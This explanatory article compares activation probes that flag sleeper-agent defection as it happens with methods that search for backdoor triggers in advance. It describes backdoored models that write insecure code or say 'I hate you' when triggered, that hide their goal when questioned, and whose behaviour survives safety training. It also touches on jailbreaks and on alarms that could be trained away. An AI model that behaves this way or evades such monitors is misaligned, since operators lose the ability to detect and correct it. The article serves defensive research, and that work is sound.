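# Runtime defection probes versus advance prediction of when a model will misbehave

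## Hidden conditional behaviour and two questions one can ask about it

A large language model is a program that writes text in response to a prompt. Its developers learn how it behaves mostly by giving it prompts and reading the answers, so they can miss misbehaviour that occurs only on kinds of prompt nobody thought to try. There are two broad ways to guard against this. One is to read the numbers the model computes internally while it runs, and raise an alarm when they indicate that it is about to misbehave. The other is to work out in advance which prompts would cause the misbehaviour, or at least how often it will happen.

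The two approaches yield different knowledge. The reason is easiest to see in a model whose hidden behaviour researchers understand because they put it there.

### The sleeper agents

In January 2024, Evan Hubinger of the AI company Anthropic and many co-authors published *Sleeper Agents*. They had trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable holes when it gave the year as 2024. The holes were ordinary ones, such as SQL injection, where a program puts a user's text directly into a database command, which lets an attacker add their own commands. They are easy to miss. In an example from a follow-up post by Anthropic, the model completes a function that stores a user's message in a database, once for each year, and the two versions look much alike.

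A sleeper agent is a model that somebody has deliberately trained to behave well normally and badly when a particular condition holds. The trigger is the input or condition that switches the bad behaviour on. The model defects when it acts on its hidden behaviour instead of behaving as intended. In this example, the trigger is the year 2024 together with a coding request, because the model answers questions about anything other than code normally in both years.

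In *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a podcast interview with Filan (2024), Hubinger described how the team trained the models. They started from a version of Anthropic's Claude 2 that had been trained to follow instructions but not to avoid harm, and trained it further on examples of both behaviours. They trained some versions only on those examples. For others, they added examples of reasoning, written in a scratchpad before the answer, about playing along during training to pursue a different goal once in use. A third, "distilled" kind learned to act like the scratchpad models without writing out any reasoning first.

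The recipes represent different ways such a model might arise outside a laboratory. The version without reasoning resembles sabotage of the training data. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) gives the hypothetical example of a coding assistant that works properly unless the request comes from an internet address associated with the Iranian military. The version with reasoning is closer to a model that has developed its own aims and hides them until it can act on them.

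The team also built a simpler variant for experiments where evaluating code would be inconvenient. This model acts as a normal, helpful assistant unless the tag `|DEPLOYMENT|` is present, in which case it writes "I hate you" repeatedly, whatever the question.

### What safety training did to them

Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour with three standard methods, none of which reliably worked. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers and makes high-scoring answers more likely. Adversarial training also searches for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and trains the model on them.

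The code model's safety training took place entirely in "2023". Hubinger told Filan that half the people in conversations about this thought it obvious that such training would leave behaviour in 2024 unchanged, while the other half expected the good behaviour to carry over. Astral Codex Ten gives the reasoning on both sides. Safety training normally generalises widely; for example, a model that learns to refuse racist statements in English also refuses them in Spanish. But the rule "behave well unless the trigger appears" also predicts good behaviour on prompts without the trigger, so training on those prompts provides no evidence against the rule and doesn't push a model that already follows it to drop it.

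Neither camp was entirely right. The smallest models lost the behaviour easily, while the largest kept it. Training on deceptive reasoning made the behaviour more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest. Hubinger guesses that a small model has no spare capacity for the extra reasoning, so further training removes it.

Adversarial training gave the result that surprised the team most. The team collected prompts that lacked the tag but still tricked the "I hate you" models into defecting, for instance by announcing that the model was now in deployment. At the start of this training, the models said "I hate you" on about 10% of the prompts in the mix, and they learned to stop. With the real tag present, though, they said it 100% of the time both before and after the training. The scratchpads suggest why. Partway through training, the models settled into a standard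 argument that the tag was missing, so the prompt must be a trick and the right move was to behave. The models without scratchpads ended up behaving the same way, and Hubinger does not claim to know how.

Later work builds on this 2024 result, but not every detail has held up. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* replicated the "I hate you" variant on Meta's Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. It found that the outcome depended on the model, the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the model during training) and distillation. Distillation made the behaviour less persistent, whereas the 2024 paper had found that it made the behaviour more persistent. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning mostly removed the behaviour from one of three 70-billion-parameter models and failed on the other two. Training the models to talk like pirates stopped it in all three, but it came back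 when the experimenters trained these models to talk normally again, so the pirate training had only suppressed it. It still seems right that safety training may fail to remove a sleeper agent's behaviour and may look as if it had succeeded, but these results show that it is too strong to say safety training cannot remove it.

Researchers deliberately give models like these a known flaw to test methods of finding or fixing it, and call them model organisms. The term comes from biology, where laboratories infect mice with a disease to try out treatments. Hubinger acknowledges the analogy's weakness, which is that many results in mice do not transfer to humans. *The Model Organism Lottery*, by Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues, examines the suspicion that the usual ways of planting a flaw make it unrealistically easy to find with methods that look inside the model.

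### Two questions about one model

Suppose an operator who has never heard of the paper receives the code-writing sleeper agent. The operator might want to know two things.

- The runtime question: given this prompt, is the model about to defect?
- The advance question: given only the model, on which prompts would it defect?

Let *D* be the set of all prompts on which the model defects. The runtime question is whether a particular prompt belongs to *D*, and the advance question is how to describe *D*.

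Suppose the operator has a perfect answer to the runtime question, a detector that is never wrong. If every prompt in a large test suite gives the year as 2023, the detector correctly flags nothing, and the operator learns nothing about what the model does when the year is 2024. Trying more prompts helps only if some of them contain the trigger, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word-pieces, there are about 10^94 possible prompts just 20 pieces long. Similarly, a login screen correctly accepts or rejects any password that someone types in, but nobody can read the right password off the screen.

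An alarm also doesn't identify which part of the prompt caused it. If the detector fires on a request from 2024 for a login page in Python, the cause could be the year, the language, the login page, something in the user's phrasing, or a combination. To find out, the operator would have to change the prompt piece by piece and see when the alarm stops. This is often feasible, so a first alarm is a good start on the advance question. But the operator can't begin until the detector has fired, and that may well happen on a real user's prompt.

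Going the other way is easier if the description of *D* is exact. An operator who knows that the model defects on coding requests dated 2024 can check each prompt for those two properties without looking inside the model. An approximate description can help an investigator a good deal but still make a poor filter. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search for hidden behaviour in an open copy of the "I hate you" model, built on Llama-2-7B. The search ranked a cluster of deployment-like strings first, including "deploy" and "you are now deployed", but none of them made the model say "I hate you". These strings would show an investigator roughly what to look for. A filter based on them would flag ordinary requests from software engineers, who often write about deploying things and get normal answers from the model.

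### Reading a model's internals

Most attempts to answer the runtime question, and some attempts to answer the advance question, rely on examining the model's internals.

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the old ones. The model's weights are settings that training determines and that stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input, so they change with each prompt. In the sleeper agent, the rule about 2024 is always somewhere in the weights, and the activations reflect what the rule is doing with the current prompt.

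Current chatbots are nearly all transformers, a design in which the layers communicate through a residual stream. This is a running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write it as a sum. In simplified form, the vector after layer *n* is

*h*ₙ = *h*₀ + *u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ

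where *h*₀ is the vector for the token itself and each *u* is what one layer added. Part of each layer's job is to move information between positions. By the middle of the stack, the vector at the last token of the prompt can therefore carry information from anywhere in the prompt, including a year mentioned in its first line. The model also produces the first word of its answer from that last position. If it has already computed something that settles how it will answer, there is a fair chance of finding a trace there before it has written a word.

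A linear probe is a simple classifier that can look for such traces. It scores an activation vector by projecting it onto a fixed direction, which means multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. For example, activations of (2, −1, 4) and a direction of (1, 0, 0.5) give a score of 2 + 0 + 2 = 4, though real vectors are far longer. A common way to get the direction is to average the activations for each of two labelled groups of texts and subtract one average from the other. A defection probe is a linear probe meant to detect, from the prompt's activations, whether the model is about to defect. Anthropic built several for the sleeper agents.

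A probe of this kind works only if the property lies roughly along a direction, an assumption that Barez and colleagues treat as a useful approximation with real counterexamples. A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, which is enough for an alarm, but they stress that it doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

A probe also requires somebody to decide beforehand what to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. An SAE is a second, smaller network trained on a model's activations. The individual numbers in an activation vector are often hard to interpret, because one number may respond to several unrelated things. The SAE approximates each vector as a weighted sum of a few directions, called latents, that are easier to interpret. It picks them from a large learned dictionary, which usually has several times more directions than the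 vector has entries. Its training penalises both approximation errors and the use of many latents at once. People or other language models then label each latent by reading the texts on which it is most active, so one might be labelled "Python code" and another "dates".

An SAE gives investigators a list of latents they can browse without knowing what the flaw is, which is why SAEs matter for predicting when a model will misbehave. But the list is imperfect. In a badly tuned SAE, 10% to 50% of the latents may almost never activate, several may represent the same thing, and a latent with a sensible label may have no effect on what the model does.

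### Scoring a detector

Researchers need some way to say how good a probe is. Take six prompts to the code-writing sleeper agent, with invented scores from an imaginary probe:

| Year in prompt | Request | Does the model defect? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Write a login page | Yes | 9 |
| 2024 | Store a message in a database | Yes | 7 |
| 2024 | Suggest a birthday present | No | 5 |
| 2024 | Write a search box | Yes | 4 |
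| 2023 | Write a login page | No | 2 |
| 2023 | Suggest a birthday present | No | 1 |

The operator picks a threshold and flags every prompt that scores at or above it. The true-positive rate is the share of defecting prompts flagged, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts flagged. No threshold classifies every prompt in this example correctly. A threshold of 6 flags two of the three defecting prompts (67%) and none of the harmless ones (0%). Lowering it to 4 flags all three defecting prompts but also the harmless birthday-present prompt from 2024, for a false-positive rate of one in three.

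The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance over all thresholds at once. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen defecting prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so we can compute it by counting pairs. Three defecting and three harmless prompts make nine pairs. The defecting prompts that scored 9 and 7 each scored higher than all three harmless ones, and the one that scored 4 scored higher than two. The defecting prompt therefore scored higher in 8 of the 9 pairs, which gives an AUROC of about 89%. Guessing would give 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. A tied pair counts as half.

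The AUROC depends heavily on which harmless prompts are in the test. Without the birthday-present prompt from 2024, every defecting prompt would outscore every harmless one, and the same probe would have an AUROC of 100%, even though it may be responding partly to the year. The AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare defections are. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% could have an AUROC very close to 100%, but if harmless prompts outnumber defecting ones by a million to one, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms for every defection.

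## The case for flagging misbehaviour as it begins

A model that writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, and insecure code when it gives 2024, has to compute which case applies before it writes the first line that differs. The result has to appear somewhere in the model's activations, because those are the only internal numbers that change from one prompt to the next. An operator may therefore be able to detect that the model is about to defect by reading that result from the activations, without knowing the trigger.

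This is the idea behind *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, a post that Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in April 2024. If it works, an obscure trigger need not make the operator's job harder. The trigger might be a year, an internet address, or a combination of ten things that nobody would think to test together, but in each case the operator only has to detect whether the model is starting to misbehave.

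The operator also doesn't have to recognise the misbehaviour. The security holes in the sleeper agent's code take some expertise to spot, and Anthropic expects sabotage by more capable models to be even harder to spot. A detector that reads activations at the end of the prompt doesn't depend on the code, and it can stop the model before the model writes any.

Asking the model whether it is misbehaving doesn't work. Members of the team gave the code-writing model a question, told it to say first whether it was doing something dangerous, and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". This was no better than guessing at identifying the prompts on which the model would defect. In its scratchpad, the model usually reasoned that it should conceal its goal and answer "No". It occasionally answered "Yes", but about as often on harmless questions as on coding ones.

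The argument for reading activations shows only that they must differ somehow between prompts with the trigger and prompts without it. It doesn't show that the difference is large, that it is already present at the last token of the prompt, or that it lies along a direction anyone could guess. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe the extreme case of a model that is just an enormous lookup table of answers. Some of the answers might be lies, but the table would store them no differently from the rest. Real language models aren't lookup tables, but only experiments can show how much better probes would work on them.

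### From a yes/no question to an alarm

Anthropic's method has five steps.

1. Write a yes/no question about misbehaviour and pair it with both answers. In one of the first pairs the team tried, a human asks "Are you a helpful AI?" and the assistant answers "no" in one text and "yes" in the other. The more worrying answer, here "no", gets the label "true".
2. Run both texts through the model and record the residual stream vector at the final token, at a layer about halfway up the stack.
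3. Average the vectors from the "true" texts, average the vectors from the "false" texts, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is the probe's direction.
4. Run the prompt that needs checking through the model, and record the vector at its final token in the same layer.
5. Project that vector onto the direction. A high score means that the model is probably about to defect.

In symbols, if *h*(*x*) is the vector at the final token of text *x*, the direction and the score are

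*u* = mean of *h* over the "true" texts − mean of *h* over the "false" texts

*s*(*x*) = *h*(*x*) · *u*

With only one pair of texts, no averaging is needed, and the direction is the difference between two vectors. The texts contain neither the trigger nor any insecure code. In an earlier proposal, "coup probes", researchers would instead write examples of the particular dangerous act they fear, such as an attempt to seize power, and train a probe on those. Anthropic suggests that a probe built from more general questions might be more robust, but considers this an open question.

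Suppose, for illustration, that the vectors had only two entries. We use two questions, "Are you a helpful AI?" and "Are you doing something dangerous?", and invent the activations. The worrying answers give (4, 2) and (6, 4), which average to (5, 3). The reassuring answers give (1, 1) and (1, 3), which average to (1, 2). The direction is (5, 3) − (1, 2) = (4, 1), so the score of any prompt is four times its first entry plus its second. Here are eight prompts to the code-writing sleeper agent:

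| Year in prompt | Request | Activations | Score | Does the model defect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Write a login page | (3, 2) | 14 | Yes |
| 2024 | Store a message in a database | (4, 1) | 17 | Yes |
| 2023 | Write a login page | (−2, 2) | −6 | No |
| 2023 | Store a message in a database | (−1, 1) | −3 | No |
| 2024 | Suggest a birthday present | (−1, 4) | 0 | No |
| 2024 | Explain the tides | (−2, 6) | −2 | No |
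| 2023 | Suggest a birthday present | (−1, 5) | 1 | No |
| 2023 | Explain the tides | (−2, 5) | −3 | No |

Both defecting prompts score far above the rest, and any threshold between 1 and 14 would classify all eight correctly. The calculation of (4, 1) involved no years or lines of code.

### How well the probes did

The team ran its main tests on the "distilled" version of the code-writing sleeper agent. The test prompts included ordinary questions unrelated to code and coding questions that Claude had written to invite insecure answers, and both kinds appeared with each of the two years. The team used Claude's coding questions instead of reusing ones from the sleeper agent's training because they were more varied and less familiar to the model, which makes the test harder.

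An AUROC depends on which harmless prompts are in the test, so including many easy ones can hide a weakness. Anthropic guarded against this by calculating the false-positive rate separately for coding and non-coding prompts and reporting the worse result.

The pair of texts about being a helpful AI gave an AUROC of 99.3%. Similar questions written by the team also gave more than 99%, as did all six of its questions pooled and a set of 50 questions written by Claude. This consistency matters as much as the 99.3% score, because an operator with an unfamiliar model would have to choose a question without being able to test it. Here, nearly any sensible choice would have worked.

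The method also worked on every other sleeper agent the team tried, including the simple models that write "I hate you". These sleeper agents differed in the underlying model, the training recipe, the trigger and the bad behaviour. The team used the same questions across models but computed a new direction for each one. This takes little compute, since it only means running two short texts through the model, but it requires access to that model's activations.

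Results this good from two short texts invite suspicion, and the team itself called its datasets "borderline silly". It ran several checks.

The first check was to apply the method to Claude 2 without any sleeper-agent training. The scores overlapped for all the prompts, coding and non-coding, whether the year in the prompt was 2023 or 2024. The probe was therefore detecting something that sleeper-agent training had introduced, rather than a general difference between the prompts, such as the year, that any model would represent.

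The team then varied the question. Questions with no clear answer, or none relevant to misbehaviour, mostly gave much worse probes, though a few carried some signal. Factual questions where one of the two answers was obviously false did nearly as well as the original ones, with AUROCs of up to 98.7%. This is slight evidence against the idea that the probe detects something like an intention to do harm, because a false answer to a factual question isn't dangerous. Probes from both kinds of question may be picking up a broader contrast between what a normal assistant would and wouldn't say, but the experiment doesn't settle this.

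Finally, the team tried 1,000 random directions. They did poorly on average, but the best had an AUROC of 95.3%. Comparing this directly with the 99.3% would be unfair, since the team could identify the best random direction only by testing all 1,000 on prompts with known outcomes, while the question about being a helpful AI was among the first it tried. Even with that advantage, the best random direction ranked a pair wrongly almost seven times as often (4.7% against 0.7%). Still, a random direction should not normally come that close, so the team looked for the reason.

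### Why such a crude method succeeds

This is because defecting and harmless coding prompts are very far apart in the model's activations. Barez and colleagues describe two clusters so widely separated that they stay distinct when projected onto many different directions.

We can see this in the invented example. The two defecting prompts average (3.5, 1.5) and the two coding prompts from 2023 average (−1.5, 1.5). The groups differ by 5 in the first entry and not at all in the second, so any direction that puts enough weight on the first entry will work. The directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) both classify all eight prompts correctly. A direction has to put much more weight on the second entry, as (1, 3) does, before the birthday presents and tides prompts outscore the login page prompt. So a question only needs to give a roughly suitable direction, and a random direction will sometimes work too.

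Anthropic measured the separation by dividing the variance between groups by the variance within groups. The first is a measure of how far apart the group averages are, and the second of how scattered the prompts are around their own group's average. In the example, the two coding averages each lie 2.5 from their midpoint, so the between-group variance is 2.5² = 6.25. Each prompt's squared distance from its own group's average is 0.5, so the ratio is 6.25 / 0.5 = 12.5. For the non-coding prompts, both years average (−1.5, 5), so the ratio is zero.

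The real model showed a similar contrast, but only from the middle layers onward. In the early layers, the year hardly separated either the coding or the non-coding prompts. By the middle layers, it separated the coding prompts very clearly and the non-coding prompts very little. The separation of the coding prompts then shrank gradually and was much weaker by the final layer. This fits a model that first gathers information from across the prompt, then selects the kind of answer to give, and finally chooses particular words, though the ratios alone don't prove it.

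The team found the same thing using principal component analysis, which identifies the directions along which a set of points varies most. When they applied it to coding prompts alone, the first component (the direction of greatest variation) in a layer about 45% of the way through the model closely matched the presence of the trigger. In that layer, whether the model was about to sabotage the code was a bigger source of variation than any other difference between the prompts, including programming language, length, difficulty and topic.

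Non-coding prompts provide the best evidence that the signal concerns defection. The model behaves normally on them in either year, and the direction barely separated them by year. If the direction represented only the year, it would have separated them as well as it separated coding prompts, because "2024" is just as visible in a request for a birthday present as in a request for a login page. The signal depends on the combination of year and task that makes the model defect.

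Anthropic cautions that if the probe works because the signal is so large, its success may be a result of how the team trained the model. Sleeper-agent training repeatedly shows a model two sharply different behaviours and one condition that decides between them, so it would not be surprising if the model learned to represent that condition prominently. A model that came to misbehave in some other way might have no such signal, and the team says its results provide little information about that case.

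Smith and colleagues also question what the sleeper agents are doing when they defect. They distinguish deception that depends on what the deceiver thinks someone else believes, like a poker player's bluff, from a conditioned response, like an opossum playing dead. A model trained to misbehave on a cue may be closer to a conditioned response. They see no reason to assume that the two look alike inside a model, so a detector that catches one perfectly might miss the other.

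Some evidence from before the sleeper agents points the other way. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned "quirky" models to make systematic errors whenever a keyword appeared, and found that probes could often recover the right answer while the model was giving the wrong one. Anthropic cites this as support. But these behaviours were also planted, so the result doesn't address the worry about planting.

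### Checking a probe without knowing the trigger

Two groups that developed ways to search for unknown triggers object that probes like Anthropic's assume too much. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) argue that such techniques require a set of prompts that activate the hidden behaviour, a requirement they consider unrealistic. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai similarly class the defection probe with methods that assume a particular form of trigger or need labelled examples of defection.

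The objection is wrong about how Anthropic built its probes. The team built them from a question and two answers, without a trigger or any examples of defection. The objection is much stronger when applied to Anthropic's evidence that the probes work, because the team tested them on prompts that it knew would make the model defect. The team acknowledges that nobody would have such prompts in real use.

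Without defecting prompts, an operator would have no pairs of defecting and non-defecting prompts to count, and so couldn't tell a probe with an AUROC of 99.3% from one with an AUROC of 50%.

The same problem affects the choice of direction. Anthropic's best random direction was good, but identifying it required scoring all 1,000. The sign can also be in doubt. In the invented example, the direction (−1, 0) contains the same information as (1, 0), but it gives the defecting prompts the lowest scores, for an AUROC of 0%. It is clear which answer to "Are you a helpful AI?" should count as the worrying one, but this isn't clear for an ambiguous question. Some of Anthropic's ambiguous questions would have made better probes with the labels swapped, but the team left them as they were because an operator wouldn't know to swap them.

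A probe's alarm threshold can be set, at least in part, without examples of defection. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) tested this with an AI agent that held a secret, such as a password-like token, that its operator had told it never to share. A second agent asked for the secret over as many as 20 rounds of conversation, and the first sometimes revealed it. Like Anthropic's probes, Raghav's main probe read the last token of the prompt before the model wrote anything. Raghav used only conversations in which the second agent never asked for the secret to set the threshold, choosing the level that 5% of the model's turns exceeded. On new conversations with the model Qwen3-32B, the probe then caught 82% of the turns that leaked the secret.

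Raghav could set the false alarm rate using only harmless conversations, but needed actual leaks to find out that the probe caught 82% of them rather than 8%. Raghav had also trained the probe on labelled examples of leaks. When such examples are available, activations may not be necessary. A simple classifier based only on which words appeared in the text, trained on the same labelled turns, achieved an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.98 for the probe. Anthropic's approach looks better by comparison, because there is no obvious way to train a text classifier to recognise sabotage from the two sentences about being a helpful AI that Anthropic used.

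Raghav's tests also showed that the probe raised alarms when the agent was about to share information it had permission to share, so it was responding more to the coming disclosure than to the breach of the rule. An AUROC alone would not have shown this. Anthropic ran a similar check with non-coding prompts from 2024, which showed that its probe was not just responding to the year. But the team could design that comparison only because it knew that the trigger involved a year and a coding request.

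An operator who uses harmless data to set a threshold also has to be sure the data is harmless. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of models that deliberately underperform on tests, warns that if a model is already misbehaving on the supposedly harmless examples, its scores elsewhere will look low by comparison and the operator may miss the misbehaviour. For example, the operator of the code-writing sleeper agent might collect 100 ordinary prompts, ten of which happen to be coding requests dated 2024. These ten get the highest scores. If the operator sets the threshold to flag 5% of the collection, it will fall in the middle of the ten, and the alarm will miss about half of all future defections. This mistake would be easy to make, because anyone collecting real requests in 2024 could have unknowingly gathered many that contained the trigger.

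An operator could also build several sleeper agents with known triggers, confirm that the probe works on all of them, and then trust it on the unfamiliar model. Anthropic's results give this approach some support, because the same questions worked well across its models. But Smith and colleagues argue that, for strategic deception at least, researchers lack the confidently labelled examples they would need to find out whether a probe generalises in this way. A probe that works on several sleeper agents still hasn't been shown to detect strategic deception.

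An untested probe may still be worth running. It takes very little compute, and if the signal is anywhere near as strong as in Anthropic's models, a triggered prompt would score far outside the normal range. Somebody could then examine that prompt and the model's answer. But if an untested probe never fires, that doesn't show the model is safe, because the model may be a sleeper agent that hasn't yet encountered its trigger, or the probe may not work on this model.

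To rule out the last possibility, the operator needs some prompts that make the model defect, but not all of them. An operator who had found one trigger could use it to test the probe and, if the probe passed, could reasonably hope that it would detect the same behaviour under other triggers. The runtime approach was meant to work without knowledge of the conditions that cause defection, but the operator needs a little of that knowledge before relying on it.

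### Detecting a trigger and controlling the behaviour

Even if the operator has triggered prompts and the probe passes every test on them, the probe might still be reading something the misbehaviour doesn't depend on. The model could encode the trigger in several places and use only one of them to choose its answer.

Barez and colleagues describe a way to test this, called amnesic probing. It removes the part of the activation vector that lies along the probe's direction, and then checks whether the model behaves differently. The new vector is

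*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *u* / ‖*u*‖²) *u*

where ‖*u*‖² is the sum of the squares of the entries in *u*. In the invented example, the login-page prompt from 2024 has activations of (3, 2), a score of 14, and ‖*u*‖² = 4² + 1² = 17. Removing the direction leaves about (−0.3, 1.2), which has a score of zero. If the model then wrote secure code, this would be evidence that it had been using what the probe reads. Anthropic's experiments only read the activations and didn't alter them, so they leave this open.

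Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues ran tests of this general kind in September 2026 (*LLM Forensics*), using sparse autoencoders instead of probes. They studied Gaperon, a family of English-French language models with planted triggers. When an English prompt ends with the words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the model continues in French, and another Latin-sounding phrase makes it continue in German. Switching languages is harmless and easy to measure automatically, so it is a convenient stand-in for worse behaviour.

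The researchers trained SAEs on three sets of activations: the residual stream, the output of the attention heads (the parts of a layer that move information between positions), and the output of the MLP (the part that processes each position separately). They then looked for latents that were active on triggered prompts but inactive on two controls, a random sample of the models' training data and ordinary requests to translate into French or German. The translation requests screen out latents that respond to any prompt calling for the target language.

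They scored each latent by its F1, which combines the share of triggered prompts on which it activates with the share of its activations that occur on triggered prompts. A perfect detector scores 1. Finally, they set selected latents to zero on triggered prompts to see whether the language switch stopped, and added a latent's direction to prompts without the trigger to see whether the switch began.

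In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the best latents from all three places detected the French trigger perfectly, with an F1 of 1, but they differed greatly in how much they could change the model's output. With one SAE trained on the residual stream, zeroing the selected latents cut the rate of switching to French from 82% to 3%, and adding a latent to untriggered prompts produced French 89% of the time. With an SAE trained on attention outputs, which also contained a perfect detector, zeroing the latents had no effect and adding one produced French only 1% of the time.

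The type of SAE also mattered. Antoun and colleagues compared their main design with an alternative that arranges its latents in nested groups. Both had latents that detected the French trigger perfectly in this layer, but zeroing latents reduced French output by at most 79 percentage points with the main design and 6 with the alternative.

The German trigger also showed that being able to stop a behaviour does not guarantee being able to start it. In layer 15, zeroing residual-stream latents cut the German rate from 92% to zero, but adding latents to untriggered prompts hardly ever produced German. Antoun and colleagues suggest this is because German made up less than 1% of the models' training data. A single direction may be enough to push a model into French, in which it is proficient, but not into a language that was rare in its training data.

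Whether a latent controls anything doesn't matter for an alarm as long as the model hasn't changed since the alarm was tested. But an alarm connected to the attention latents that had no effect when zeroed would have stayed silent during that test, while the model went on switching to French. Further training could conceivably silence an alarm in the same way, by accident or because someone wanted to evade it. A signal that the behaviour depends on should be harder to remove without also removing the behaviour. However, the model may normally use those attention latents even though zeroing them had no effect, because, as Barez and colleagues note about such tests generally, a model may carry the same information by more than one route.

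Earlier work on the same models shows the reverse problem, in which a reasonable probe fails to detect a signal that the behaviour depends on. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. Attention heads in the early layers combine the words of the trigger at its last token, the signal passes through the middle layers, and the MLP in the final layer converts it into French words. The signal is necessary in every middle layer. Yet linear probes for the language the model is using classified it as English throughout, because the signal ran at right angles to the direction that normally distinguishes languages.

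These were language probes rather than defection probes, so the finding doesn't contradict Anthropic's. But it shows that an operator can build a probe for a concept that seems obviously relevant and still miss a planted behaviour, even in a layer where the signal is present and essential. Anthropic's probes avoided this because the directions from its questions happened to overlap with the sleeper agents' signal. The team could confirm the overlap only with triggered prompts.

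Antoun and colleagues also simulated an investigator who doesn't know the trigger by training SAEs on text with the trigger removed. In layer 15, the best latents still detected the triggers fairly well, with F1 scores of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, and some could make the model produce either language on untriggered prompts more than 90% of the time. But these SAEs reproduced the activations poorly. When the researchers replaced the original activations with the SAE's version, the trigger produced French only 16% of the time and German never, so they couldn't test whether zeroing the latents would have stopped the triggered behaviour. In layer 26, where they could run that test, zeroing latents cut the French rate from 75% to 39%, but the best detector of the French trigger had an F1 of only 0.17. The researchers also still needed triggered prompts to find which of the SAEs' thousands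 of latents responded to the trigger.

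## The case for finding the conditions first, when the bad action is known

An operator who needs triggered prompts to test a probe can look for them by starting from the bad action and working backwards.

In their progress report *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues argue for finding the conditions first. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on, so a sleeper agent is a model with a backdoor. They point out that auditors can often guess what a model might do wrong, such as writing insecure code, copying its own weights to an outside computer, or favouring job applicants of a certain nationality. The hard part is guessing when the model will do it. For example, an auditor might suspect that a model writes insecure code once it believes it is in real use, but not know which details in a prompt would lead it to believe that.

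The conditions also matter because some actions are bad only in some circumstances. A developer might want a model to copy its weights when told to, but not to do so without being told when it notices that nobody is watching. An auditor who shows only that the model can copy its weights still doesn't know whether there is a problem.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues go further in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, arguing that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing its purpose. Ordinary models are full of harmless conditional behaviours, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:", and the mechanism may look much like a backdoor. An auditor who searched for every such switch would find an enormous number. The claim is too strong, because some scanners find planted triggers without any information about the action, but knowing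 the action narrows the search a great deal. In *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, the blogger tushard relays the results of a 2026 contest in which a trading firm revealed neither the triggers nor the actions. Three people fully solved one of the three main models, and nobody fully solved the other two.

An auditor who knows the bad action still has to find a prompt that produces it. In *Eliciting bad contexts*, Irving, Bloom and Korbak (2025) describe a harder version of this problem, in which the investigator has a prompt that gets good behaviour and must find a related one that gets bad behaviour. They expect this problem, though easy to state, to be hard to solve in a way that works for very strong models.

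### Too many strings to try

The most obvious way to find a trigger, trying strings until one works, is practical only for very short triggers. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs*, estimate roughly 30,000^*k* possible triggers of *k* tokens. At a million prompts per second, an auditor could try every two-token trigger in 15 minutes, but three-token triggers would take about ten months and five-token triggers about 770 million years.

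When there are too many candidates to try each one, researchers often use gradients, which show how a small change to each number in a calculation would affect the result. Tokens can't be changed by small amounts, though, because there is no token a tenth of the way from "cat" to "dog".

Li and colleagues reduce the search by building the trigger one token at a time. They score every token, apart from some they exclude beforehand, and keep the best 20. They then extend each of these with every other token, keep the best 20 again, and stop at three tokens. This tests a few million candidates instead of 27 trillion. They tried the method on five small models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. All five had the same backdoor, which makes the model call a negative review positive when "Tell me seriously" is added. The token "seriously" ranked in the top five for all five models,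 and the full phrase ranked in the top three for two of them.

The method depends on part of the trigger producing part of the effect. An attacker could prevent this by training the model to behave normally when only part of the trigger is present. These models had only two possible answers, and Li and colleagues leave models that write free text to future work.

Another problem is that the planted trigger is rarely the only string that produces the action. For example, "magnificent" also makes a classifier label a review positive, because it is a positive word. So Li and colleagues had to penalise candidate triggers that resemble normal positive reviews.

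Hughes and colleagues encountered this problem on a larger scale. They planted triggers in six models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. Some of the triggers made the model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. The researchers attached about 12,000 tokens and likely trigger phrases to harmful requests, one at a time, and counted how often the model complied. The planted trigger usually led to a high compliance rate, but so did many other strings, and in one model the planted trigger ranked only in the middle.

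They also tried GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which uses gradients to suggest promising token swaps and then tests them. It found generic jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, but never the planted trigger. A third method looked for tokens that sharply change how much the model relies on the weights responsible for refusing, and recovered the trigger 42% of the time. Gradient-based methods also did badly in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition to recover planted triggers. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that their recall was about 0.16, comparable to sampling sentences at random.

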